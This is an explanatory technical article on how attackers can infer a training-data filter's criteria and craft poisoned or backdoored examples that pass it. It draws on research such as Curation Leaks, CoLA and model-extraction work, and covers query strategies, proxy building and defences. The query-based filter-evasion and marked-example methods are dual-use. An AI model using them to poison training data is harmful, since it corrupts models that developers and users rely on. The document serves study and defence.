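# Poisoned training examples made to pass data filters: how a filter's criteria can be inferred, exploited and defended

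## What is a training-data filter, and how could someone attack it?

A training-data filter is any rule or model that selects which candidate examples are used to train a language model. Developers start with far more candidates than they use. These include archived web pages for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and pairs of requests and answers for instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches the model to do what users ask. Many candidates come from strangers, because anyone can publish a web page and developers also take instruction records from public datasets and data vendors. Some of those strangers may want to poison the model by placing or altering training examples to change what it learns. A filter can block such examples, but the examples it keeps are evidence of its criteria, and an attacker who works out those criteria can write poisoned examples that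 meet them.

### Why developers filter

Filtering produces better models for the same amount of training. In *GneissWeb* (2025), Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM cut a public web dataset from 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) to about 10 trillion. Models trained on the smaller set scored an average of 2.73 percentage points higher across 11 benchmarks than models trained on the original. They also removed repeated passages, so the gain can't be attributed to the filters alone. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites two earlier datasets, FineWeb and DCLM, as evidence that learned classifiers bring substantial gains over hand-written rules alone.

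The same reasoning holds for instruction tuning. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on every available record is costly and can lower quality. Model owners therefore score the records and train on a small, high-scoring subset.

### The route of a web page

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes the stages that a web page, such as one about sourdough on a home baker's website, passes through.

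The page comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and software strips out the HTML to leave readable text. Rule-based checks then remove pages from blocklisted addresses, very short and very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages full of repetition or stock spam phrases. Next, a small, fast classifier identifies the language, and the pipeline keeps only English text. After a final set of sentence-level rules, 38.8 billion of the original 252.6 billion documents remain.

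Deduplication shrinks the pool again. Removing exact copies leaves 12.8 billion documents, and removing near copies, such as the same article under different sites' headers, leaves 9.8 billion. A third pass deletes long passages that recur across the collection, which brings the count to 9.7 billion. If the sourdough page is still there, it has passed through a pipeline that removed about 96 in every 100 documents.

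A quality classifier then scores the page. The Olmo developers trained it to distinguish collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations from a sample of ordinary web pages, so "quality" means resemblance to the first group. They sort pages into 24 topics, divide each topic into 20 tiers by score, and draw more heavily on the upper tiers. In one example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include each page in the top 5% seven times.

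Other pipelines use similar parts in a different order. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) checks the language right after extracting the text, then removes exact copies, which cuts 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and only then applies its blocklist.

### The route of an instruction-response pair

An instruction record is much shorter, such as the request "Explain why bread dough rises" with a three-paragraph answer. The decisive stage for these records is usually a selector, a filter that scores every record and keeps a fixed number, k, of the highest-scoring ones. This is called top-k selection. Selectors score different things. Ren and colleagues study LESS, which estimates a record's influence on training; IFD, which measures difficulty; and DEITA and AlpaGasus, which rate quality.

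If the pool holds 10,000 records and the owner sets a budget (the share of the pool that the selector keeps) of 15%, the selector keeps the 1,500 best-scoring records, and the cutoff is the score of the last one kept. Whether the bread answer passes therefore depends on the other 9,999 records as well as its own score, and an answer that passes in a weak pool may fail in a stronger one. Because the number of records kept is fixed, each poisoned record that gets in also takes the place of a clean one.

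### Filters for usefulness and filters for security

None of these criteria concerns an author's intentions. One of the IBM filters is a readability formula that adds the number of words in a document to the number of very short words, then divides the total by the number of sentences. A clear, well-organised page that gives a false account of why dough rises can do well on that formula and on a classifier that rewards the style of a helpful explanation. Some pipelines do remove offensive material. Gohari and colleagues mention a word list in the C4 dataset and toxicity classifiers in Dolma. Those checks catch openly offensive text, but poisoned examples need not contain any.

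Filters built to catch poison instead assume that poisoned samples differ from normal ones, so they look for outliers or suspicious clusters. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this data sanitization. One early method added each example to the training set in turn and threw it out if the model's accuracy fell. According to NIST, sanitization works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy poison. For instruction data, Ren and colleagues also distinguish ordinary "utility" selectors from safety-hardened ones.

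Developers often rely on a usefulness filter to remove harmful records too, as Ren and colleagues observe. Much harmful text on the web is also badly written, so a quality filter removes some of it, but it removes less when someone writes the harmful text carefully. Joint guidance from US and partner agencies, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) carries on its website, recommends filtering both to reduce the effect of poisoned inputs and to secure high-quality data, though it describes removing malicious data at web scale as a best-effort endeavour.

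### Poison, backdoor, trigger, payload and proxy

Suppose a prankster slips fifty records into the training data of a baking assistant. In each one, the question contains the phrase "blue teapot", and the answer gives sound advice and then ends with a rhyme about ducks. These records are the poison. If the assistant then answers ordinary questions normally but adds a duck rhyme whenever someone mentions a blue teapot, it has learned a backdoor, a behaviour it shows only when a particular cue is present. The phrase "blue teapot" is the trigger, and the rhyme is the payload, the part of a poisoned example that carries the effect the attacker wants. Real experiments have used equally arbitrary triggers, such as the letters "cf" at the end of a sentence, an example given in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025).

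Poison can also work without a trigger. Fifty records that name Sydney as the capital of Australia may teach an assistant to make that mistake for all users, all the time. Ren and colleagues test refusals of harmless requests, false facts and insecure program code as payloads.

A proxy is the attacker's own approximation of the filter. Suppose a cook wants a magazine to print her recipe. She compares recipes the magazine has printed with some it turned down, and draws up a checklist to predict the editor's choice. The checklist is her proxy for the editor, and she tests her drafts against it before she sends one in.

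Researchers use "poisoning" loosely, as Fendley and colleagues complain. Some include attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished, corrupted model, which no data filter could stop. An attacker who goes through the filter supplies only examples, and the developer does the training.

### Four steps, and what would make each one fail

Ren and colleagues do not assume, as studies of poisoning typically do, that the poison is already in the training set. Their attacker supplies records but cannot alter the selector, the training procedure or anyone else's data, and cannot see which records the victim finally selects. The full attack has four steps for an attacker who does not already have the filter.

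1. Observe what the filter keeps. The attacker collects evidence of its choices, from released datasets, scores or the behaviour of a trained model. This step fails if the developer releases too little, or has changed the filter since. It also goes badly if the attacker can see what the filter kept and has no idea what it discarded.

2. Build a proxy. The attacker fits a model to those observations, or submits test examples to the filter and learns from the responses. A proxy can be right about most examples and still be useless, because excellent pages and obvious junk are easy to sort and the attacker's examples may lie near the cutoff. Even a perfect copy of a selector's scoring rule leaves a gap. It shows how the attacker's candidates rank against one another, as Ren and colleagues explain, while the cutoff also depends on the clean pool and the budget.

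3. Craft examples that the proxy accepts. The two aims pull against each other: Ren and colleagues found that raising a record's score tends to wash out its payload, and that a bluntly preserved payload makes the record look low in value. The step fails if no wording satisfies both.

4. Have the examples admitted with their effect intact. A proxy may imitate one stage of a pipeline that has many. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces web pages with planted comments through filters of the kind that Olmo 3 uses. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% the language checks and 47.1% the quality classifier, which comes to 5.5% overall. That last figure is a survival rate, the share of submitted poison that the filter keeps. Admitted poison can still fail, if there are too few examples to change the model or if later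 training undoes the change.

An attacker does not always need every step. If the developer has published the filter, the attacker does not have to infer its criteria. Someone who knows nothing about the filter may still get some poison through by submitting a large amount. A fair test of the first three steps is therefore how much more of the poison survives when it is tailored to the filter than when it is written without knowledge of the filter. Ren and colleagues use this kind of baseline for one of their payloads. Tailored poison is an example of an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

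### How much the attacker knows

Security researchers usually classify attackers by their access to the model. In the standard version, given by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, white-box attackers have full knowledge of the model, black-box attackers can only send it queries, and grey-box attackers have something in between. When poisoned data must pass a filter, the attacker's knowledge of the filter also matters. This can differ from their knowledge of the model, since a company might use a public filter to select training data for a secret model.

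| What the attacker has | What it shows | What the attacker must still guess |
|---|---|---|
| Published filter | The scoring rule or classifier itself | The cutoff, where it depends on the rest of the pool |
| Known method, unknown settings | The types of check and their order | Thresholds, training examples, private lists |
| Visible scores | A number or grade for particular examples | The rule behind the score, and often the cutoff |
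| Visible selection mask | Which examples the filter kept and discarded | The scores, and how close each example came to the cutoff |
| Trained model only | The behaviour that the selected data produced | Which examples went in, and why |

Open research projects often publish their filters. The Olmo developers, for example, released their quality classifier and named the datasets used to build it. An outsider can score a page with the classifier, but the page's tier also depends on how other pages on the same topic score.

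An attacker can know a filter's method without knowing its settings. The language check requires a confidence above 0.5 in *CuraWeb* and above 0.65 in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The CuraWeb blocklist also combines public lists with rules its developers wrote.

Ren and colleagues consider suppliers who get different amounts of feedback, from exact scores to coarse grades to none at all. They do not study fully private selectors or feedback that consists only of rare, delayed acceptances and rejections, both of which would make the attacker's task harder.

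A selection mask is the list of examples a filter kept and discarded, without their scores. When a developer releases a filtered dataset drawn from a public archive, anyone can infer the mask without a leak by comparing the dataset with the archive. The result is only approximate, because deduplication also removes pages, regardless of their quality.

Commercial developers tend to reveal less. Gohari and colleagues note that the companies behind leading models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral did not release their pretraining data and shared little about how they had made it. An outsider who has only the trained model can try membership inference, which tests whether a dataset or training run included a particular record.

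The rows of the table run only roughly from more knowledge to less, because an attacker may learn more from a mask that covers millions of pages than from exact scores for a dozen.

### From spam to training data

People were working around text filters long before chatbots existed. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who added words typical of legitimate email to their messages. They distinguished active attacks, in which the spammer can test messages against the filter, from passive ones, in which the spammer has to guess. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they found that passive attacks using random or common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter, a simple statistical filter that weighs each word separately. A precursor to the idea of a proxy appears in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*.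 Earlier research had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly, but Lowd and Meek asked how an attacker could learn enough about it to construct an attack.

Some spam filters kept learning from incoming mail, so a sender could corrupt the filter as well as evade it. NIST describes an attack in which spam contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and a filter that learned from those messages began to block real mail. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier. According to NIST, they relied on the filter's continuous updates. Attackers get far fewer rounds of trial and error against a language model trained on a fixed collection of text.

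An attacker who poisons a language model through its data filter combines the two spam-era methods, evading one model, the filter, to corrupt another. Backdoors came from a separate line of work. In the 2017 BadNets experiments, which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack, image classifiers learned to give a chosen wrong label to any picture with a small added patch.

As developers turned to web-scale datasets, it became cheap to get data into the candidate pool. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. According to Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost as little as $60.

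## What does selection reveal about the filter?

An attacker who wants to imitate a filter can look for evidence of its choices in the scores, the selection mask and the trained model. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked all three in *Curation Leaks*.

Wahdany and colleagues studied selectors that search a public pool for examples resembling a small private collection. A hospital, for instance, might use a few thousand scans that it cannot release to choose similar pictures from the public web, then train a model on the public pictures alone. The researchers found that an outsider can sometimes work out which private images guided the choice, even though keeping the scans out of training appears to protect the patients.

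The private images, which the researchers call targets, are part of the filter, because replacing them changes which examples it keeps. They play much the same role as the example texts behind the Olmo quality classifier. Testing whether a particular image was a target is a form of membership inference, although the image only helped to choose the training data and was never in it.

In every version of the attack, the attacker has the public pool, knows the selection method and tries to identify which targets on a list of candidates the developer used. The list is a demanding requirement, because an attacker without a copy of a private scan cannot test whether the developer used it.

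### What the scores give away

One of the two selection methods in the study compares images directly. Its score for a public image x is

s(x) = max cos(φ(x), φ(t)),

where the maximum runs over all the private targets t. The function φ is an embedding, which turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The cosine measures how closely two lists agree, and it reaches 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Each public image therefore gets a single number, its similarity to the closest target (its "nearest neighbour"), and every other target drops out of the calculation.

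Suppose an attacker suspects that a developer used one or both of two private images, A and B. The attacker has copies of both and of three public images, and can compute every similarity. The last three columns give the scores the selector would produce in each case.

| Public image | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Score with A alone | Score with B alone | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
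| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If the developer releases the scores 0.90, 0.40 and 0.60, the attacker knows that A was in the private set and B was not. The first score equals image 1's similarity to A. Image 2's score of 0.40 rules out B, because it would have been at least 0.80 if B were in the set.

Wahdany and colleagues turned this reasoning into a voting scheme. For each public image, the candidate whose similarity matches the released score gains a vote, and any candidate with a higher similarity loses one. In the example, A ends with a score of +3 and B with −1.

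Another attack adapts the likelihood ratio attack, a general-purpose method that does not rely on the details of the scoring formula. The attacker runs the selector 256 times on different random halves of the candidate list and records a public image's scores in the runs with and without a given candidate. The attacker then checks which of the two sets of scores the released score fits better. Because the signal could be lost among millions of scores, the attack uses only the public image whose score changes most when that candidate is included.

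The public pool in these experiments was CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 million images with captions. Six datasets were used as the private target, one at a time: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (everyday objects and animals), Food101, RESISC45 (satellite images) and PatchCamelyon (medical images).

A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On nearest-neighbour scores, voting reached about 0.95 and the likelihood ratio attack about 0.6. Voting did as well as a hypothetical attacker who draws every possible inference from the scores, so a better algorithm would not improve the result.

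### What the list of kept images gives away

A developer who withholds the scores and releases only the chosen images gives the attacker less information. Suppose the selector keeps the two best of the three images above. It keeps images 1 and 3 if A is the only target, 2 and 3 if B is the only target, and 1 and 2 if both are targets. These lists all differ, so the attacker can still identify the targets. But if the selector keeps only one image, it chooses image 1 both for A alone and for A and B together, so the attacker cannot tell whether B is a target.

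With thousands of candidates, nobody can try every possible set of targets. Wahdany and colleagues start by assuming that the developer used every candidate, then run the selector and compare the result with the real list. In the example, the selector picks images 1 and 2, while the real list is 1 and 3. Wrongly selecting image 2 is evidence against its closest target, B. Image 3 is missing, which counts in favour of A. The attacker drops B, runs the selector again and gets the right list.

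The attack takes about ten rounds at full scale. Wahdany and colleagues report that it recovered every target that influenced the selection.

### Targets that leave no trace

Many targets had no influence. Suppose the private set also contains an image C, with similarities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 to the three public images. Each public image is closer to A or B than to C, so C doesn't change the scores. An attacker who sees the scores or the list can therefore only guess about C.

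In the medical dataset, 98.28% of the targets were not the closest match for any of the 12.8 million public images, compared with 34.16% in STL-10. The attacks did worse on datasets where more of the targets lacked influence, and the medical images were harder to attack than CIFAR-10.

This protection depends on the other targets. With B gone, image 2 scores 0.60 if C is in the set and 0.40 if it is not, so C becomes detectable. Wahdany and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale when they removed the most exposed 5% of 5,000 CIFAR-10 targets to see whether that would protect the rest. The removed images had been the closest match for 31.1% of the public pool. Once they were gone, other targets became the closest matches, and more than 80% of the targets became more vulnerable.

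### Averaging over the targets

TRAK, the other selection method in the study, estimates how much training on a public example would help a model with the private targets. It works with gradients, which describe how an example would shift the model's parameters during training. In simplified form, its score is

s(x) = (1/n) Σ Φ(x) · G(t),

where the sum runs over all n targets, G(t) is the gradient for target t, and Φ(x) is a processed version of the gradient for the public example. Every target contributes to every score, so none can hide behind a closer neighbour as C did. But each contribution shrinks as the set grows. Adding one target to a set of 100 changes the average far more than adding it to a set of 25,000.

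The results for TRAK look contradictory at first. In the main experiments, attacks on its scores did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. In the paper's section on defences, an attack on unprotected TRAK had a true-positive rate of 100% at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it caught every real target while wrongly flagging only 1% of the candidates the developer did not use. Guessing would catch 1% of the targets at the same false-positive rate.

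Both figures come from attacks on scores, so where the attacker observes cannot explain the difference. The 100% comes from a test on CIFAR-10 with only 1,000 targets. In other experiments in the paper, TRAK exposes all its targets when the target set is small and protects them as the set grows. Wahdany and colleagues do not say how many targets they used for the near-random result, but a larger set is the most likely explanation.

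Size may not be the whole explanation, though. Because a TRAK score is a sum, an attacker can use least squares, a standard fitting method, to find the combination of targets that best reproduces the released scores. In an experiment with 25,000 targets, this attack still had an AUC of about 0.94 after the researchers removed 5% of them.

Leakage also depends on how many numbers represent each example. When Wahdany and colleagues changed the image-based method to compare each public image with the average of the targets, the attack's true-positive rate fell from 98.4% to 1.6%. TRAK also averages but leaked more, which the researchers attribute to its gradients having 32,768 numbers each, compared with 768 for an image embedding. A developer therefore cannot assume that averaging alone makes scores safe to publish. Adding calibrated random noise, a technique called differential privacy, reduced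 the leakage from both methods.

### Reading the selection through a trained model

In the third version of the attack, the attacker will see only the finished model, so they have to plant marked examples in the public pool before selection begins. A marked example is useful if the selector admits it only when one particular target is in the private set, and if its admission changes the model in a way the attacker can detect.

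In the example with A and B, suppose the training set has two places. The attacker plants a fourth public image that has a similarity of 0.20 to A and 0.85 to B. If only A guides the selection, the planted image scores 0.20 and the filter leaves it out. If B also guides the selection, the planted image scores 0.85 and the filter selects it along with image 1.

The attacker also gives the planted image a caption about something unrelated. The selector scores only the image, so the caption does not affect whether the pair is admitted. But a model trained on the pair gives the unrelated concept a higher probability than it otherwise would. The attacker can test for one target with at most five queries to the model.

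TRAK gives low scores to images with wrong captions, so the researchers kept the correct captions and added unrelated information to them. TRAK still rated these examples highly, and the added information still left a signal in the model, though a less consistent one.

These marked examples are a mild form of poison. They are designed to pass a selector and then alter the model, but their payload does little damage, and Wahdany and colleagues found no loss in the model's usefulness. The design relies on knowing the selection method and having a copy of the target.

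The most successful reported attack on nearest-neighbour selection was on the satellite images, with 100 targets. It correctly identified 21.4% of the private images that guided the selection, while wrongly flagging 1% of images that did not. TRAK was more vulnerable than nearest-neighbour selection when the private set was small, but attacks on TRAK became much less successful as the set grew.

Wahdany and colleagues obtained the 21.4% by checking directly whether the selector had admitted the marked examples, not by querying trained models. Training a model for every test would have taken too much compute, so they checked only once, beforehand, that marked examples leave a signal in a trained model. An attacker with access only to the model would have to detect that signal each time, and any errors would lower the success rate.

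In the experiments, the check worked with only five marked examples. They left a detectable signal in a training set of 1,000,000, the largest size tested, though the signal varied more as the set grew. But each model trained on 10 million samples in total, so at that set size it trained on each marked example about ten times. In the Olmo 3 example, even the top 5% of web pages appear only seven times. The experiments also used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and a language model might not pick up the signal as easily.

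### Finding the records that a selector discarded

A released dataset can also reveal records that were removed from it. *Data Lineage Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a data provider that collects an HIV patient's data for a medical model but prunes that data as redundant before training. An auditor who tests the model for that patient would find nothing. The researchers investigated whether someone with only the pruned dataset could still show that the provider had once processed the record.

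The attacker holds a mix of records that the provider discarded and records it never had. The attacker adds batches of these to the released dataset, reruns the pruning method on each combination, and counts how often the method removes each record. With most pruning methods, the counts for records the provider never had clustered at the low end, while the counts for discarded records spread further upwards. The attacker uses other data to choose the threshold for classifying a record as discarded.

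The researchers tested twelve pruning methods on three image datasets. When the attacker knew the method and the fraction of data kept, and had to classify every record, the success rate ranged from 50%, about chance, to just under 70%. Other versions of the attack reached 100% in some tests, but they classify only the records with the most informative counts and leave the rest undecided.

An attacker can estimate what fraction of records the provider kept by using mark-recapture, a technique biologists use to count wild animals. The attacker marks some records before the provider collects them. If 200 marked records go in and 80 turn up in the released dataset, the provider kept about 40%. In the experiments, the estimates were nearly identical to the true fraction. The calculation assumes that the marked records are typical, since unusually good ones would make the selector look more lenient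 than it is.

The attack still worked when the attacker guessed wrong about both the selection method and the fraction of data kept. When the provider kept 20% and the attacker assumed 40%, the success rate fell by about 6%. When the provider kept 40% and the attacker assumed 80%, it fell by about 17%. These are relative declines, so a fall of 17% would reduce a success rate of 70% to 58%, much of the way back to the rate expected from guessing.

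### Records that the selector keeps choosing

The same four researchers later extended the idea to trained models (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *CoLA* separates two kinds of membership. A record has training membership if the selector kept it and the model trained on it. It has selection participation if it was in the pool, even if the selector discarded it. Revealing participation alone could harm the HIV patient, because it shows that the patient's data was in a medical collection.

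The Choice Leakage Attack (CoLA) relies on a selector's tendency to keep choosing the examples it favors when the surrounding data changes, which the researchers call inclusion stability. The attacker runs the selector on many overlapping subsets, or windows, and counts how often it picks each record. In the image experiments, each window held 20,000 records and started 500 records after the previous one, so every record appeared in 40 windows.

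If the selector picks a record t times in n windows, the record's membership score is

1 / (1 + e^−(t − n/2)).

A record scores 0.5 if the selector picks it in 20 of its 40 windows, almost 1 if the selector picks it in 38, and almost 0 if the selector picks it in 8. The attacker labels every record that scores above a chosen threshold as a member.

The main test used CIFAR-10 and nine selection methods, and the attacker knew both the method and the share of data it kept. The table gives the average results, with true-positive rates measured at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is looser than the 1% used in the Curation Leaks experiments.

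| Share of data kept | Training membership: AUC | Training membership: true positives | Selection participation: AUC | Selection participation: true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 42.2% | 0.61 | 14.2% |
| 40% | 0.89 | 60.1% | 0.82 | 42.7% |
| 60% | 0.89 | 60.4% | 0.97 | 88.6% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 49.8% | 0.92 | 91.9% |

Standard attacks, which rely on the trained model's outputs, had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 for participation. The AUC for participation rose steeply as the selected share of the pool grew to 60%, probably in part because a selector with a small budget rejects most of the pool, and a rejected record rarely has a high inclusion count. Both AUCs fell between 60% and 80%, although Li and colleagues (2026) say that the risk becomes more severe as the share grows.

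When the attacker does not know the selection method, CoLA uses a rough substitute for the selector. It groups the records in each window by similarity and assumes that those closest to the centre of a group are the likely choices. On images, this black-box version beat the other attacks by about 5 percentage points of AUC, a much smaller lead than when the attacker knew the method. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, its AUC for participation was above 0.80.

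That language result is weak evidence about real data filters. The "selection" in those experiments came from a membership inference benchmark, not from a quality filter. The benchmark's creators had removed non-member texts that overlapped heavily with member texts. The formula for the black-box score also doesn't include the target model's answers, and on text it uses similarities from a separate embedding model. The attack may therefore be detecting differences between the benchmark's two groups of text that existed before training.

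### Leaking records and leaking the rule

All these attacks on selection test whether a developer used a particular record, as a target, as training data or as a candidate. Someone who wants to poison a model instead needs to predict whether the filter will admit an example that does not exist yet. An attack can succeed at the first task without helping with the second. In the main CoLA test, the attacker already has the selector and could score new examples with it directly. The attack adds information about which other records were in the pool, which might help the attacker estimate the cutoff.

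Leaked records come close to revealing the rule in one case, though, when a developer uses nearest-neighbour selection with a public embedding. The set of targets is then the only secret part of the scoring rule, so an attacker who recovers the targets can compute the score of any new image.

Even then, the copy may give the wrong scores for new images, which are the ones the attacker most needs to predict. Image C had no effect on the scores of the three public images, so an attacker could reproduce all three without knowing that C was in the set. But a new image made to resemble C might score 0.95 with the real selector and 0.30 with the attacker's copy.

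Recovering the rule is much harder if the attacker does not know the method, and neither Wahdany and colleagues nor the two papers on pruned data attempt it. Li and colleagues (2024) come closest, using mark-recapture to recover one setting, the fraction kept. Their attack can also work when the attacker assumes the wrong pruning method, but its success does not reveal the right one. Learning an unknown rule from accepted and rejected examples is a separate problem that requires a proxy.

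A trained model can also reveal what kind of data its developer chose, even when it doesn't reveal any individual record. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that needs a model's weights (its learned parameters) from before and after fine-tuning. It uses gradients to pick texts from a public collection that could stand in for the original training data. On AG News, a news-classification task, a model trained on randomly chosen texts was 65% accurate, while one trained on texts picked by the method was 80% accurate, against a benchmark of 88%. The picked texts were useful for training even when none of them had been in the original data.

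A sample of the right kind of text could be more useful to a poisoner than a list of confirmed records, because the poisoner can imitate it. But the sample includes no rejected examples, so the poisoner cannot use it to locate the filter's cutoff. Few outsiders will have the model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning, unless the developer releases both sets or fine-tunes a public model and releases the result.

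Li and colleagues (2026) argue that leaked selection choices may reveal what kinds of samples a pipeline keeps or discards, and that this could make poisoning more targeted and take less effort. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

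## How can an attacker build a proxy of the filter, and how accurate must it be?

An attacker who submits a poisoned web page may wait months to learn whether a filter kept it. A proxy gives a result immediately, so the attacker can test thousands of drafts in private and submit only the most promising. The attacker can get a proxy in three ways: by running the developer's own filter if it is public, by training an imitation on examples that the filter accepted and rejected, or by using a different model that happens to make similar decisions.

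Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured how many queries an attacker can save by copying a model first. Their example comes from a different setting, in which the attacker reconstructs the faces used to train a recognition model. An earlier method needed about 20,600 queries to the model for each face, or some 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then recovered all 40 faces from the copy.

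### Running the published filter

An attacker knows the scoring rule of a public filter such as the Olmo quality classifier, but still has to prepare text the same way the developer does. Different software for removing HTML might leave in a menu or drop a caption, which could change the score. The developer may also have retrained the classifier before filtering data for the next model.

### Learning a private filter from its answers

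A linear filter multiplies each measured feature of a text by a weight and accepts the text if the total reaches a cutoff. Suppose one measures two features, a and b, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The attacker keeps b at 0, raises a, and finds that the filter starts accepting at 4. With a at 0, it starts accepting when b reaches 6. Four units of a are therefore worth six units of b, and the attacker can write the rule as 3a + 2b ≥ 12. The real filter may use weights of 30 and 20 and a cutoff of 120, but the attacker's rule accepts exactly the same texts.

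Binary search finds each of these boundary points quickly. The attacker tests a value of 5, which the filter accepts, then 2.5, which it rejects, then 3.75, and so on, halving the range each time. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the number of steps as

log₂(G / η), rounded up,

where G is the width of the starting range and η is the precision the attacker wants. For a precision of one part in a thousand, log₂(1,000) is 9.97, so the search takes 10 queries.

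An attacker needs 20 such searches, or 200 queries, to recover a linear filter with 20 features. The filter's rule has 20 weights and a cutoff, but only their ratios matter, so the 20 boundary points are used to solve for 20 unknowns.

This example assumes that every feature can carry a text across the cutoff by itself, and that the attacker knows which way to move it. The method in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* needs neither assumption. It finds two inputs that differ in a single feature and fall on opposite sides of the boundary, then moves close to the boundary and measures every other feature from there. They proved that the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, rather than exponentially.

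Scores make the job much easier. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, returns a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + β)),

where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and β a constant. The attacker knows x and sees the probability, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With 20 features there are 21 unknowns, and 21 queries are enough. None of them depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

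Tramèr and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on models they had trained on public or synthetic data. The table gives average query counts and how often the copy agreed with the original on test data.

| Type of model | Queries with scores | Agreement | Queries with labels only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Linear, several classes | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
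| Small neural network | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on the two-class models, 50 times as many as solving equations from the probability scores. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack against linear models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only labels.

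The neural networks in the table had one layer of 20 hidden units, so they were far smaller than the language models that score text today. But a large scorer can still be easy to copy. If a developer applies a secret linear rule to a public embedding of 768 numbers, the rule has only 769 unknowns, and an attacker could use the same equations to recover them from 769 exact scores.

### Filters that look for words

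A text either contains the word "yeast" or it doesn't, so there is no range of values to search by repeated halving. For linear filters with yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever change the decision is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the vocabulary grows.

An attacker can get a message through without knowing how every word affects the filter. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm starts from a message that passes and repeatedly tries to bring it closer to the one the spammer wants to send. When every change counts equally, the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half the time, the result was within 17% of the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending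 on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found the pair of messages needed to start, one that the filter passes and one that it blocks.

Nelson and colleagues extended this idea to filters whose accepted or rejected examples form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. They showed that an attacker can find an example that passes and is nearly as close as possible to the one they wanted, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features, even though reconstructing the region's boundary can take exponentially many. An attacker who gets quick answers from the filter may therefore not need a proxy.

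Writers also can't set a text's features independently. Adding a word changes the page's length and perhaps its readability score. Tramèr and colleagues studied a mild form of this problem, in which the service converts the attacker's input into features before classifying it. Lowd and Meek's line searches don't work in that case, but training an imitation in rounds, each time querying the points where its predictions were least certain, worked about as well as before on linear models.

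### Late, noisy and one-off answers

The 200-query calculation depends on a filter that doesn't change and answers immediately and correctly. Nelson and colleagues similarly assume that the filter is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the attacker knows its features and can query any point. People who supply training data can rarely rely on any of these conditions.

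Delay alone is enough to make the attack impractical. The attacker can run the 20 searches in parallel, but each search takes ten rounds because every test depends on the previous result. If the attacker learns each result only when the developer releases a new model, every six months, ten rounds take five years.

With only one release to learn from, the attacker has to choose every test in advance. Locating a boundary to one part in a thousand then takes 999 tests per feature, or 19,980 for all 20. Web pages that differ by a thousandth of one feature would also be near copies, so deduplication could remove most of them before the quality filter scored them. The attacker would see that the pages had disappeared and could easily conclude that the quality filter had rejected them.

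A delay matters much less if the attacker eventually sees exact scores, because the 21 queries for a logistic regression filter fit into a single batch. Publishing the scores with a dataset could therefore undo much of the protection that slow feedback provides.

Now suppose the answers are immediate but one in ten is wrong. All ten answers in a search are right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so about 13 of the 20 searches contain at least one error. After an early error, a search stays in the wrong half of the range. The attacker can repeat each query nine times and take the majority answer, which raises the total to 1,800 queries and gives an 84% chance that all 200 majority answers are right. Lowd and Meek likewise noted that if a spam filter misclassifies messages at a fixed rate, a spammer can send more test messages and average out the errors.

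Averaging works only if the errors are independent. If the pipeline deletes copies, submitting nine identical pages yields at most one useful answer. An attacker who sees only the trained model must also infer each answer, for instance by planting marked examples as probes, and this inference adds further errors.

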